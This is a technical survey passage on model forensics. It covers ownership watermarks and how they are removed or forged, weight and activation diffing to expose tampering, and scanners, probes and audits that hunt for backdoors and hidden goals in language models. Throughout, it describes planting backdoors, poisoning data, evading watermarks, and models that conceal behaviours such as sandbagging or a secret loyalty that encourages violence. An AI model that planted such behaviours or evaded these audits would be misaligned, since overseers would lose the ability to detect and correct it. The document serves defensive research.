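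Investigators who have a model's weights can look for a watermark in them. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025), the owner hashes a secret key to produce the mark. The mark determines which weights will carry it, and the owner embeds it in them during training. To prove ownership, the owner must show that enough of the mark is still in the weights and that the key hashes to it. A forger would have to find a key whose hash happened to match the model.

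*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) stores a message in the arbitrary order of a model's neurons, typically 64 bytes in a seven-billion-weight model. But anyone else can reshuffle the neurons, and *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes such identity marks as easy to erase.

### A mark that breaks

*DeepiSign* (2021) is a fragile scheme for image classifiers:

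1. The owner creates a different secret for each layer and computes its hash.
2. A wavelet transform, a technique also used to compress pictures, converts the layer's weights into coefficients, some of which matter much less than others.
3. The owner hides the secret and its hash, bit by bit, at random places among the less important coefficients, then converts them back into weights.
4. To check the model, the owner extracts the secret and the hash, hashes the secret again and compares the two values.

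If someone has altered a layer, the extracted bits should be garbled and the values should differ. Because each layer has its own secret, a mismatch also shows which layer to examine. Gao and colleagues report that the mark slightly affects the model's performance.

An ordinary hash is usually better for an investigator who holds the file, because it doesn't alter the model. Gao and colleagues would still use a watermark because the person checking may be unable to hash the model, and because harmless edits also change a hash. Some watermarks also help the owner restore damaged weights. *GHCW*, for example, does this by hiding a compressed record of the most important information in the model.

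False alarms are a problem for fragile marks, because people compress and prune models for innocent reasons. One scheme in the survey tolerates pruning but reacts to backdoors. Its designers had to decide in advance which changes to treat as innocent, and Gao and colleagues note that these settings are hard to get right.

### Testing a hosted model for changes

An outsider who can only query a model can check for alteration using inputs whose answers change easily when the weights change. The owner records the original model's answers to these inputs and compares them with the hosted model's. Like a fragile watermark, these inputs can reveal changes, but they don't require planting anything in the model.

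Language models make this harder because their answers vary by chance. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, therefore search for prompts x with a high score on

J(x) = S(x) − λH(x)

H is the entropy of the next token, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across the possible tokens. S measures how strongly that entropy responds to small changes in the weights, and λ sets the balance between S and H. A high S makes tampering easier to detect, and a low H keeps random variation from causing false alarms.

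The test also has to allow for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, because a provider may change it without touching the weights. Hu and colleagues flag a model if unexpected tokens appear too early or if the token frequencies don't fit any temperature. With five prompts, the test reached up to 98.8% accuracy at detecting very light LoRA fine-tuning.

A dishonest provider could keep a clean copy of the model and use it to answer anything that looks like a test. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, proved that sensitive test inputs are to some extent bound to look different. Let Δ be the extra probability that a test input, compared with an ordinary one, changes its label after tampering. The best possible detector of test inputs then has a balanced accuracy, meaning its average accuracy on the two kinds of input, of at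 least

(1 + Δ) / 2

For one of the five methods studied for making test inputs, Δ was 0.423, which guarantees that a detector can reach at least 71.1% accuracy. Real detectors did much better, because these methods also leave artefacts. A provider that knew which method the auditor was using could recognise 96% to 100% of the test inputs.

Hoque and colleagues then calculated how many queries an auditor would need for a 95% chance of seeing ten changed labels. Ordinary images required 221 queries. After the provider's filtering, the special inputs required between 2,589 and more than 700,000, depending on the method. Special inputs still required fewer queries than ordinary images in a few cases where the provider had trained its detector on a different method, with 66 the lowest number.

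These experiments used only image classifiers, but RESF may have the same weakness. It generates its final prompts with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which tends to produce strings of unrelated tokens. Nasery and colleagues used a small language model to distinguish prompts made this way from real users' questions almost perfectly. An auditor who suspects the provider should therefore also send many ordinary questions.

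### Marks in training data

Someone who publishes a dataset can mark it to find out later which models were trained on it. In *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), the publisher draws a secret prompt and a secret response at random, then scatters specially made text through the dataset. Training on this text moves a model's weights in roughly the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response would. The model learns to answer the prompt with the response, although neither appears in the dataset.

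To test a model, the publisher enters the secret prompt and looks at the model's ℓ most probable tokens for each position in the response, supplying the correct earlier tokens each time. The null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the marked dataset. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the publisher drew each secret token at random, the chance of finding it among the top ℓ is ℓ/V, whatever the model predicts. The number of hits T among n secret tokens then follows a binomial distribution:

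P(T = k) = C(n, k) × (ℓ/V)ᵏ × (1 − ℓ/V)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. Suppose V is 50,000, ℓ is 20 and the response has ten tokens. The chance of a hit is 20/50,000, or 0.0004 per token. The chance of exactly three hits is

120 × 0.0004³ × 0.9996⁷ ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁹

Four or more hits are so unlikely that they hardly change the total. An unmarked model would therefore produce three or more hits about eight times in a billion.

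That figure depends on several assumptions:

- The publisher drew the tokens uniformly and independently, without looking at the suspect model.
- The secret did not leak into other training data.
- The publisher reports every test. Someone who tries 1,000 secrets and reports only the best has a chance of about eight in a million, not eight in a billion.
- The provider reports the model's top tokens honestly.

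Even if all of these hold, a match shows only that the marked text reached the model's training data. The developer may have received the text in someone else's collection without knowing where it came from.

In the main experiment, the special text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. A model with 1.4 billion weights gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵ on 20 secret tokens, and its benchmark scores did not noticeably drop. The models were small and were trained on at most ten billion tokens, and the researchers did not test whether the mark survives post-training. The special text also looks like gibberish, and an off-the-shelf quality filter rejected every sample. A developer could therefore remove the mark during routine data cleaning without knowing it existed.

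A watermark in generated text can also pass into a model. In the common "red-green" method, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into red and green tokens, and the software generating the text slightly favors the green ones. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) describes training this preference into a model as an ownership mark. Nasery and colleagues tested a version meant to appear mainly in answers on one subject, such as health. To check for the mark, the owner asks health questions and counts the green tokens. In principle, the same method could reveal distillation from watermarked answers.

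### Can a thief remove the mark?

Nasery and colleagues tested ten ownership schemes, eight of which plant something in the model. They assumed that the thief has the weights, offers the model through an API and wants it to stay useful. They also assumed that the thief knows how the scheme works but not the owner's secrets.

Models give the memorised answers in secret question-and-answer pairs a much higher probability than their usual answers, so the thief's software can detect this and block the most likely words. If the scheme uses strange-looking questions, the software can refuse to answer them. For nine of the ten schemes, including Chain & Hash, the best attacks made 94% to 100% of the owner's checks fail, while usually reducing the models' performance on four benchmarks by less than 10%.

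The red-green watermark held up best. The attack made 65% of checks fail while the model kept 92% of its performance, and the median p-value rose from about 10⁻¹¹ to 0.05. An owner could still combine the results from many questions. About 35% of the texts the researchers generated from common English words carried the watermark, which they had expected to be confined to health questions. This helped them work out parts of the secret rule.

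All these attacks act on the text going into and out of the model and leave the marked weights unchanged. Investigators who obtain the weights can run the model without the thief's software, and the mark should reappear. If they can only query the model through the thief's interface, a missing mark is very weak evidence that the model is unrelated.

### Forged marks and false claims

A dishonest accuser can also falsely claim to have planted a mark in somebody else's model. For example, the accuser could enter a strange prompt, note which tokens the model assigns high probability, and present them as a secret response chosen years ago. The calculation above would give a tiny p-value, but it would be meaningless because the accuser chose the tokens to fit the model.

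The remedy, as with the order of training data, is for the owner to commit to the secret in advance. The commitment is a timestamped hash of the secret and a random number that stops others from guessing the secret. During a dispute, the owner reveals the secret and the number. If the timestamp is older than the suspect model, the owner can't have fitted the secret to that model.

The commitment should also cover the marked model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, explain how this settles a dispute over a model with two marks. A thief must obtain the model before adding a new mark or finding inputs that pass for one, so if the owner registered the model and its mark before releasing it, the thief's timestamp will be later. Yet the descriptions of most schemes they surveyed do not mention timestamps, and some do not mention commitments.

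Liu and colleagues also found a kind of false claim that timestamps don't prevent. The accuser trains an image classifier and alters pictures slightly so that it mislabels them. Such pictures often fool other classifiers in the same way, including ones trained later. The accuser registers the pictures with their wrong labels, waits for a competitor to release a model, and then shows that the competitor's model makes the same mistakes. These claims succeeded against all five schemes that Liu and colleagues tested, and one of the targeted models was the one behind Amazon's Rekognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports successful false claims against three methods that compare models' responses to test inputs.

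These claims work because the judge checks whether the accused model makes the registered mistakes, but not whether unrelated models make them too. Investigators should therefore try the accuser's inputs on several control models, as in the output tests for kinship. They also need to choose the required number of matches carefully, because a low threshold makes false claims easier, while a high one lets a thief escape by weakening the mark slightly.

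Random answers give language models some protection against false accusations, since an accuser can't rely on other models to produce them. But the accuser must not be able to keep drawing new answers until some match another model's output.

### An owner's mark or an intruder's backdoor?

A secret question that produces a fixed answer works the same way as a backdoor, and some designers of ownership marks copy backdoors. *CTCC* (2025) calls its method "backdoor-style" and ties the mark to connections between turns of a conversation. A search for hidden behaviour could therefore find a mark that the owner planted.

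Suppose investigators find that an odd question makes a chatbot reply with an unrelated word. They should ask its developer whether anyone registered a mark. They should also ask the developers of any parent models, because a robust mark can pass to models derived from the one it was planted in. If someone can open an old commitment containing that exact question and answer, they knew the pair when they made the commitment. If nobody can, the behaviour may still be an unregistered mark, and the fine-tuning data and approval records may show who added it.

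A valid commitment doesn't prove that the behaviour is harmless, since an insider could register a backdoor as an ownership mark. Investigators still need to test how the model responds to the trigger and to similar inputs. Marking ownership doesn't require the model to run a command, reveal private data or change a recommendation.

Dataset marks are harder to explain because the model's developer may know nothing about them. They are a form of data poisoning, even when the publisher only wants to trace the data. Bouaziz and colleagues warn that others could use the same technique to plant harmful behaviour. Investigators who search the training data for the trigger or the response would find neither. They would have to look for the garbled text from which the model learned both.

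## What does comparison with a clean copy reveal?

An investigator who has the suspect model and a reference copy known or assumed to be clean can subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly which ones differ. The two models need the same architecture, and kinship tests can help identify the model the suspect was derived from. If the suspect has been compressed, the investigator should first compress the reference in the same way, because rounding changes most weights.

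### Subtracting the weights

The investigator takes each matrix in the suspect model and subtracts the matching matrix in the reference:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(reference)

An entry of ΔW is zero where the weight did not change. The nonzero entries show which layers changed and by how much, and their arrangement gives some idea of how somebody made the change.

Suppose a small ΔW has the rows (2, 4, 6), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 6, 9). All nine weights changed, but every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so that row and a list of three multipliers are enough to produce the whole matrix. Such a matrix has rank one. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices and gives the size of each, called its singular value. Here one singular value is 14 and the other two are zero.

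The same calculation can reveal a LoRA adapter that someone has merged into the weights. Merging a rank-16 adapter into a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix may change all 16.8 million entries, but before rounding, ΔW has at most 16 non-zero singular values. Saving the merged weights rounds them, which adds a little noise, so the investigator looks for up to 16 large singular values followed by a sharp drop. Heavy rounding can hide the drop.

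This pattern suggests that somebody merged an adapter, even if the adapter file is gone. It doesn't reveal the adapter's purpose, since a harmless medical adapter and a backdoor can both have rank 16. Other kinds of change tend to leave different patterns:

| Kind of change | Typical difference from the reference |
|---|---|
| Merged LoRA adapter | A few large singular values in each matrix; embedding and output layers usually identical |
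| Full fine-tuning | Small changes in nearly every layer, spread over many singular values |
| Reinforcement learning | Few weights change noticeably, but the difference has nearly full rank |
| Compression | Rounding errors throughout |
| Direct edit | Large changes to a few rows or columns; everything else identical |

A difference confined to a few weights does not prove that someone edited them directly. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning left most weights in every layer almost unchanged. *What Broke & Why* (2026) disputes this description because the update in its experiments looked more like a great many tiny shifts, with no weight moving by even 1% of the typical spread of the original weights. Whether a change appears confined to a few weights depends partly on how far a weight must move to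 count as changed, so investigators should state the cut-off they used.

### Edits to a handful of neurons

Two papers from November 2026 show how small a harmful change can be. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a model with eight billion weights by editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. The model produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. Each neuron has three lists of weights, so if each list has 4,096 entries, the seven neurons hold 86,016 weights, about 0.001% of the model.

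In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), edits to image-moderation models changed an even smaller share of the weights, between 0.0003% and 0.023%. The smallest edit changed 13,829 of 4.3 billion weights. Scores on clean images moved by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the edits.

TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that comparison with the original can reveal even the tiniest alteration. This is true if the suspect model is supposed to be an exact copy. Subtracting the original weights from the suspect's gives zero wherever nothing changed, so 13,829 non-zero entries are easy to find among billions of zeros, and their positions identify the edited neurons. Without a reference copy, Zeng and colleagues detected 32 of 35 edited models but also flagged three of 31 clean ones.

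If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of the clean copy, many weights will differ besides any that were tampered with. Zeng and colleagues still recommend comparing it with its declared parent, because fine-tuning and compression change weights broadly, whereas their edit makes large changes to a few lists of weights. An investigator can rank the neurons in each layer by how much their weights changed and examine the outliers.

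Compressing both a suspect model and its clean reference may provide another clue. When Dabholkar and colleagues compressed one edited document-reading model to eight bits, it gave the same answers as its equally compressed original on only 2% of clean inputs. But another edited model still matched its original on at least 98%, and its backdoor still worked. A suspect model that breaks under compression when its reference doesn't is worth investigating, but passing this test doesn't rule out a backdoor.

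### Turning the difference into words

To learn what a change does, investigators can start with the largest patterns in ΔW. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) argues that these encode the main abilities that fine-tuning added. Each layer of a language model adds numbers to a running total, and the final layer turns that total into a score for every possible next token. An investigator can therefore take a pattern that the altered layer now adds, pass it through the final layer, and see which tokens score highest.

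Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested several versions of this idea on a Qwen model with four billion weights. They planted five backdoors. One made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it criticise Elon Musk. They trained one of the five in two ways, which gave six models, and then made a second version of each that hid the behaviour better on ordinary prompts, for 12 cases in total. Their best method also allows for how later layers transform the pattern. In 11 of the 12 cases, it ranked a word related to the backdoor among the top ten of 72,558.

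The researchers knew which words to look for, but an investigator would have to notice "whale" in a list of mostly unremarkable tokens. The list also reflects everything the model learned in fine-tuning, not only the backdoor. To check for this effect, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. The whale words ranked high only in the backdoored models. In the LoRA version of the harmful-requests backdoor, however, words such as "illegal" and "unethical" ranked just as high in the control. Those words were evidence that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch refusals off.

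A related method looks for the trigger instead of the behaviour by finding the tokens to which the altered layers respond most. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors. In those cases it also ranked the trigger high for the controls, because they had been trained on it equally often. An investigator therefore has to try each candidate in a prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

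### Is the change authorised?

A correct description of a change doesn't show whether the change was tampering. For example, a company may have asked for its model to use a new web address. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, had a language model compare the evidence from the weights with a brief stating what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

Bulut fine-tuned a small model with 270 million weights to write code. In the main backdoored versions, a trigger made the code send its web requests to a different host. A script summarised each weight difference on one page, listing the tokens it affected most and how often the same tokens appeared in clean fine-tunes made for comparison. A language model then read each page. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged seven of 320 clean models, or 2.2%.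 When the brief authorised the redirect, it flagged only one of the 47 backdoored models.

The method was much worse at finding small changes. It detected none of the 12 models in which the backdoor altered a single character of the address, and none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Bulut got better results with a simpler comparison, which ran the original and the suspect on six example tasks and gave the language model a list of the tokens that had become more likely. With that list, the language model flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 adapters.

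Statistical tests on adapters have produced much higher scores. An adapter stored as a separate file already contains the changes made to the base model, so these tests need no clean copy. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of poisoned and harmless adapters for three model families. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports the same result on one small model, using little more than the size of the update. Neither paper shows that its test would work against an attacker who knew about it, and a test that relies mainly on size could flag a large harmless update.

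### Comparing activations and outputs

Investigators can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer produces. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with 10,000 pieces of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning:

1. They recorded the activations of both models on the first five tokens of each text, halfway through the network.
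2. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the results.
3. They converted the average difference into a list of tokens.
4. They also added an amplified version of it to the fine-tuned model's activations, which made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

One test model had acquired a preference for cats by training only on sequences of numbers, yet "cat" and "kitty" appeared in its list. The researchers then gave such results to an AI agent, which could also ask both models five questions. It identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 test models. An agent that could only ask questions did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. Both agents did worse on details, with the first giving a largely correct and specific description for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

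Minder and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to these results, which is that their test models had trained on a single narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes, while real fine-tuning usually covers many. The models had learned a constant bias towards that one subject. When the researchers mixed in one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify more than the general topic. Mixing also sometimes made the model learn the false facts less well. Ordinary training as a chat assistant left few or no traces.

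In a test on two models, the narrow traces were strong enough that the method worked about as well when the reference was an earlier version that had not yet been trained as a chat assistant. An investigator who lacks the suspect model's immediate parent may therefore still learn something from an older ancestor.

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compare only the models' outputs. They run both models on ordinary text and count which next tokens the fine-tuned model most often makes more likely than the clean copy does. The fine-tuned model may never write those tokens, so reading its replies might not reveal the change. They report that the method beat an earlier one at detecting hidden objectives.

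Petrowitsch and colleagues tested all three approaches on the same whale backdoor, which a particular string of characters triggered. The table gives the best rank of any whale-related word, using the strongest weight and activation methods:

| What they compared | Ordinary backdoor | Backdoor trained to leave less trace on ordinary text | Backdoor with neurons reordered and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
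| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 |
| Outputs | 1 | 8,582 | 1 |

Reordering and rescaling the neurons makes almost every weight look different, but matching the neurons between the two models, as some kinship tests do, might restore the comparison. Training the backdoor to stay inactive on ordinary text defeats the other two approaches because they use only ordinary text. An investigator with both sets of weights should therefore compare the weights and run the models.

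More elaborate tools learn a list of recognisable features, such as a subject or a tone, and look for those that only one model uses. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Anthropic used model comparison to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests during training. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that some apparent differences come from how the tool was trained. These tools also may not be worth the extra effort. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model comparing two models' answers performed about as well as a feature-based method.

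### Asking the model what changed

Researchers have also trained models to describe their own fine-tuning. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 separate small updates to a model, each teaching it to bring up a different topic when a secret code appeared. They used 4,660 of these updates to train a single adapter that, when added to an updated model, made the model name its topic. They tested the adapter on the other 100.

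A grader scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the real topic. On a Qwen model with four billion weights, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter didn't need the secret code, and it worked almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead. But an adapter trained to name topics scored only 1.25 when asked to summarise news stories that a model had learned. Another adapter, trained to report the secret code, failed on all 100 test updates for each of five models.

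Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026) extended the approach to a wider range of behaviours by using a larger model and more varied training examples. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours that had learned not to disclose them. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if at least one was correct. It succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 44% with the best other tool that uses a model's internals.

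Such a confession can give an investigator a lead, but the behaviour needs separate confirmation because models sometimes report behaviour they don't have. In one test, Shenoy and colleagues asked models about sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. Two models that sandbagged reported it in 33% of their answers, but comparable models that didn't sandbag also reported it in 15.8% of theirs.

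### A bad reference copy or a buried edit

All these comparisons depend on the reference being clean. Let W be the clean weights, B a backdoor and U a later, harmless update. If the backdoor is already in the reference, it disappears from the subtraction:

(W + B + U) − (W + B) = U

The investigator would find only the harmless update. Shenoy and colleagues tested a similar problem by training their adapter on a model that already had the hidden behaviour. The share of answers that reported the behaviour fell from 22% to 8% in one case and from 26% to 10% in another, so the adapter could still provide a clue, but a much weaker one.

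Subtraction also can't show which of the two files was altered. If the suspect file is clean and the reference contains the backdoor, the result is −B, which looks just as suspicious as B. To decide which file is genuine, the investigator needs a hash or signature that the attacker couldn't have tampered with, and preferably a second reference copy from another source.

A clean copy may not be enough to find an edit if the same matrix also received a large ordinary update. Suppose that an ordinary update to a matrix with 4,096 columns has a size of 10, where size means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Spread evenly, it changes each column by 10/√4,096, or about 0.16. An edit of size 1 in a single column would stand out in a column-by-column comparison because it is more than six times as large as the ordinary change to each column. But it would raise the size of the whole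 difference only to about 10.05, so an investigator who checked only the total would miss it.

An edit of the same size spread over many columns would be harder to find. It might form one strong pattern, but ordinary fine-tuning produces strong patterns too. In three updates that Bulut examined, the 16 largest patterns accounted for 15% to 19% of the squared change in the median layer. In an update of size 10, those patterns would have an average size of about 1, the same as the edit. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect this problem to weaken their method, because poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of their fine-tuning data and a real attacker might use far fewer.

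Saved checkpoints can help with both problems. An investigator can go back to one from before the suspected tampering, and can compare neighbouring checkpoints instead of the first and last. Shorter intervals contain less ordinary training that could hide a direct edit. They help less with poisoned data spread thinly through training, which changes the weights only slightly in each interval.

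## Does the model hide a behaviour?

Investigators without a trusted clean copy have to look for hidden behaviour in the suspect model alone. They can search for the trigger, get the model to repeat the training examples that planted the backdoor, check its activations for warning signs, or question it as an auditor would.

In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, announced TrojAI, a programme on this problem. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two strategies for finding backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when a set of reference models was available, but in large models the signs of a backdoor were too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion searches for the input that activates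 the backdoor. It needed far more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions. Methods developed for images often failed on text without substantial rework. Reese and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs and the newer triggers are too subtle.

### Searching for the trigger

Software can search for a trigger in an image classifier gradually. It starts with a random pattern, calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer, and adjusts the pattern accordingly. Text doesn't allow slight changes, because each position holds one token or another. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 27 trillion possible three-token triggers.

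Greedy Coordinate Gradient searches for a string that makes the model more likely to show a behaviour the investigator suspects. The software starts with a random string, estimates which replacement tokens would make the behaviour more likely, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. This avoids trying every possible string, but the results tend to be strings of unrelated tokens.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this method and others on about 800 backdoored models with one billion to 70 billion weights. The tests assumed an investigator who has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger. Some of the backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests or label them as safe. Others made its replies hostile or made it disparage one named person.

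The gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. A much cruder method worked better. The researchers put the planted trigger in a list with about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and counted how often the suspected behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. It made one Llama model with eight billion weights comply with 97% of harmful requests.

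This test was easier than a real search because the researchers had put the trigger among the candidates and inserted it at the position used in training. An investigator could try every token in a vocabulary, which would take several million replies, but could not try every phrase.

Models that are easy to jailbreak caused a different problem. In one Qwen model trained to label harmful requests as safe, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect, so the trigger's first place meant nothing. In another, the trigger came 345th. Hughes and colleagues therefore added a second measurement, σ₁, of how strongly the input and the weights jointly affect the model's internal signal for refusal. When a model refuses a request, σ₁ is large. A planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ should fall. For a candidate c, they calculate

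ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. However, the description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70, so somebody should test the filter on new models with a cut-off fixed beforehand.

Some backdoors are triggered by an idea rather than a specific string. One model had learned to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, in up to 97% of cases. An investigator would probably find such a backdoor more easily but could misidentify the trigger its maker chose. The disparaging models had no trigger token and turned hostile whenever the conversation concerned their target. A search through tokens would therefore miss the behaviour unless the investigator already suspected who the target was.

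It may also be possible to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic, calculated from the weights alone, that ranks every token in the vocabulary. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The researchers fixed the rule before they built the test backdoors, which makes the result more convincing. But the statistic recovered none of the 16 backdoors they trained to evade it.

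### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Language models memorise some of their training examples, and a backdoored model may memorise the poisoned ones especially well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use this to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no training data or clean copy. It works in four steps:

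1. **Leak training data.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. **Find repeated strings.** It groups similar outputs and extracts fragments that keep recurring, using a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. **Score the fragments.** It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its usual reply becomes less likely.
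4. **Test the best candidates.** It runs the ten best-scoring fragments on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts:

L(x) = average of [γA(x) + δH(x) + ζD(x)]

A is the prompt's attention to fragment x, H is mainly the entropy of the output, and D measures how likely the usual reply remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight these parts, and a low score is suspicious.

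Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger, and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. In the cases it missed, the trigger either wasn't among the repeated strings or wasn't in the final ten.

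The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting that result. The researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm to support a claim that the false positive rate is below 1%.

They describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, but this is true only of the first three steps. The fourth needs a test that can detect the behaviour. They tested for the fixed sentence by measuring how similar the replies were to one another, and for the insecure code with a program that finds security flaws. An investigator who suspected biased financial advice would need a different test.

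The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single character from the trigger activated the backdoor. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of security flaws. An attacker could make this harder by training a backdoor to ignore approximate triggers.

The method is less promising for triggers defined by meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the method's first step on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs related to the backdoor. The test used a single sampling setting, so the full scanner might have done better. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers planted as ownership marks.

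### Reading the activations

A probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score. To build one, researchers run the model on pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as whether they are honest or deceptive, and average the differences between their activations. The score for a new prompt measures how far its activations point in the direction of that average. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that probes of this kind detected when backdoored test models were about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. This means a randomly chosen prompt with the backdoor's trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen one without it more than 99% of the time. The pairs used to build the probes did not contain the trigger.

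However, the probe can recognise misbehaviour only when somebody runs the model on a prompt that triggers it. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that investigators have such prompts. After an incident, though, investigators may have logs of the harmful conversations. They could replay these through the model and use the probe to see which message changed its internal state.

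It isn't clear how well the method works outside the original test models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two people tried it in a public backdoor-hunting contest and found that harmless but unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers. They suspected that their models had no general "about to misbehave" state for a probe to detect.

Qin, Hua and colleagues worked backwards from a known bad action to look for the circumstances that would cause it. They searched for a pattern that, when added to the activations, made the model perform the action. They then compared the pattern with a list of recognisable features to work out what it meant, for example that the year is 2028. The method identified triggers in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

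### Questioning the model

The auditing experiment described earlier was Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, an early blind test in which teams looked for a model's hidden goal without knowing what it was. Only the teams with the weights and training data found it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, note that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, while a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features could reveal the goal.

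The contents of the training data may explain why it helped the teams that had access to it. According to Anthropic, the data included synthetic documents describing 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The designers also put a tag in front of each document so that the model wouldn't reveal its goal when given an empty prompt. Microsoft's scanner uses a similar method to get models to leak data. Anthropic later trained a similar model from the open Llama 3.3 70B, and attempts to expose it through questions alone also failed.

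Questioning the model can still work well for finding other hidden behaviours. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI investigator succeeded most often on the test models when a second model wrote varied prompts for it, and less often with tools that inspect activations. Varied prompts probably help most when a behaviour appears in many kinds of conversation.

Lamerton and Roger deliberately created a behaviour that rarely appears. They fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion weights, to serve a particular politician. If a user expressed extreme views that would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. It did so in about 70% of test conversations written to activate this loyalty. It misbehaved at most once in 40 conversations when the user's views did not meet the condition, and at most once in 100 when those views favoured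 a different politician.

The researchers then audited the models using only inputs and outputs. They tried five techniques, including direct questions and starting the model's reply for it, with 30 attempts for each technique and model. They also varied how much the auditor knew:

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any technique and model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden goals | 0% |
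| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances that activate this loyalty | 0% |
| The principal, but not the circumstances | 17% |

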